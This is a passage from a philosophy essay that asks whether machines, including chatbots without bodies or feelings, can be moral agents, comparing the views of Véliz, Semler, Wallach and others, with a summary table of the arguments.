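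Véliz also argues that machines follow proxies for moral reasons. A programmer could tell a machine not to make people frown or cry, but a child may cry at a vaccination she needs, and no list of exceptions would be complete. This is a strong objection to reading cues without context, but it is weaker against models that learn from examples and can take the vaccination into account.

Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons is also dated. Chatbots now often change their answers when a user gives them a reason, sometimes too easily. Véliz could still say that the reason doesn't matter to the chatbot, so the dispute again depends on whether anything can matter to a system that doesn't feel.

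Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a moral agent need not be conscious. Semler divides moral agency into four capacities: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding them. An agent could, on this view, have enough of each capacity without any conscious experience. For example, it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is usually wrong, and how pain changes what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like.

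People also often understand wrongs they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one, and people can understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its suffering is like. Véliz accepts that people need not have felt every kind of pain, but thinks they need some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler doubts that this basic experience is enough, since someone who has only been sad may badly misjudge what depression is like.

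If a person born unable to feel physical pain kicked someone, few people would excuse him on the grounds that he had never felt the pain of a kick. This supports Semler's argument but doesn't settle the matter, because such a person has still felt fear and grief. Semler admits that the argument is speculative in one respect, since nobody has met an agent that clearly had moral understanding but had never felt anything. Semler also doesn't expect to convince philosophers who base responsibility on emotions, such as Strawson and Shoemaker.

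Neither Véliz nor Semler treats reading social cues as essential to moral agency. Véliz's condition concerns the agent's own feelings, so a sentient person who is bad at reading faces can easily meet it. Semler requires an agent to identify what is morally relevant, but the information can come from any source. One of Semler's examples is a person who knows that causing pain is wrong but struggles to recognise pain in people's faces.

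### Whether some decisions need a body

Wallach argued in his 2006 lecture that some forms of moral reasoning require a body, which would mean that a computer without one could not make certain decisions about people. But chatbots now make moral decisions every day, though not always well. People ask them, mostly through text, whether to leave a husband or report a colleague, and chatbots must decide whether to help with a letter that may be a suicide note.

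One reason a moral agent might need a body is to act. DeBaets requires an agent to affect the physical world, but she allows its body to be remote or spread over several places. A chatbot that persuades someone to phone his sister has affected the world through him, so this requirement excludes very little.

A moral agent may also need a body to perceive. A chatbot that receives only text can't feel a resident's arm stiffen, so it shouldn't decide whether to continue a lift. But cameras and pressure sensors could send that information to a chatbot running in another building. The text-only chatbot's limitation is therefore its lack of access to the room, and a human nurse on the telephone lacks much of the same access despite having a body.

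Wallach's claim is strongest if understanding what is at stake requires a body. People learn what hunger, illness and a frightening touch are like by having bodies, while a chatbot learns about them from people's descriptions. The chatbot's success shows that a system without a body can use moral knowledge to give advice well, but not that such knowledge could exist if nobody had ever had a body. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether knowledge learned from others is enough for moral understanding.

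### Which arguments are about agency

Formosa and Ryan use a classification by the philosopher James Moor that helps separate the two readings of Wallach's requirement. An "explicit ethical agent" represents moral considerations and acts on them, whether in only one domain, such as lifting residents, or across nearly all of life. A "full ethical agent" also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Formosa and Ryan count advice programs and chatbots without bodies as possible explicit agents. Véliz denies that the two categories differ, because she thinks nothing could really act from moral considerations without sentience.

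The table shows which claim each argument supports if it succeeds.

| Argument | Are social cues essential? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Blair: people learn from victims' distress | Yes, while they are learning | An account of how people become moral agents |
| Malle and Scheutz: a robot can spare people pain without feeling it | Only where nothing else shows what people feel | Competence in a role |
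| Coeckelbergh: the appearance of emotion may suffice | Yes, mainly in its responses | Acceptance in a role |
| Balkenius and colleagues: a robot needs emotions and values of its own | Yes, as part of its training | One way to build a moral agent |
| DeBaets: an agent must recognise others' needs | No, if it can learn of them in another way | A condition of agency |
| Strawson: a responsible agent can take part in blame and apology | No, if words are enough | A condition of agency |
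| Véliz: an agent must be sentient | No | A condition of agency |
| Semler: an agent needs moral understanding but not consciousness | No | The possibility of agency without feeling |
| Wallach: some decisions need a body | Yes, where the evidence is in faces and movements | Competence in some roles |

Véliz has a practical reason for refusing to call machines moral agents. If people blame a machine, its makers and owners may escape blame. This is a reason to be careful about what we use the label for, but it doesn't show that the label is false. A company can be responsible along with its managers, and a care home that set a careless threshold would remain responsible for it even if its robot were a moral agent.

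These objections still leave a modest requirement, that a moral agent have some way of learning what others feel or want, whether from faces, words, records or other people. Without it, the agent could not act on reasons that depend on those feelings or wants. It might still keep promises or refuse to steal, but it couldn't tell when keeping a promise had begun to hurt someone. Jerry was never in that position, because his family could explain that they had been worried.
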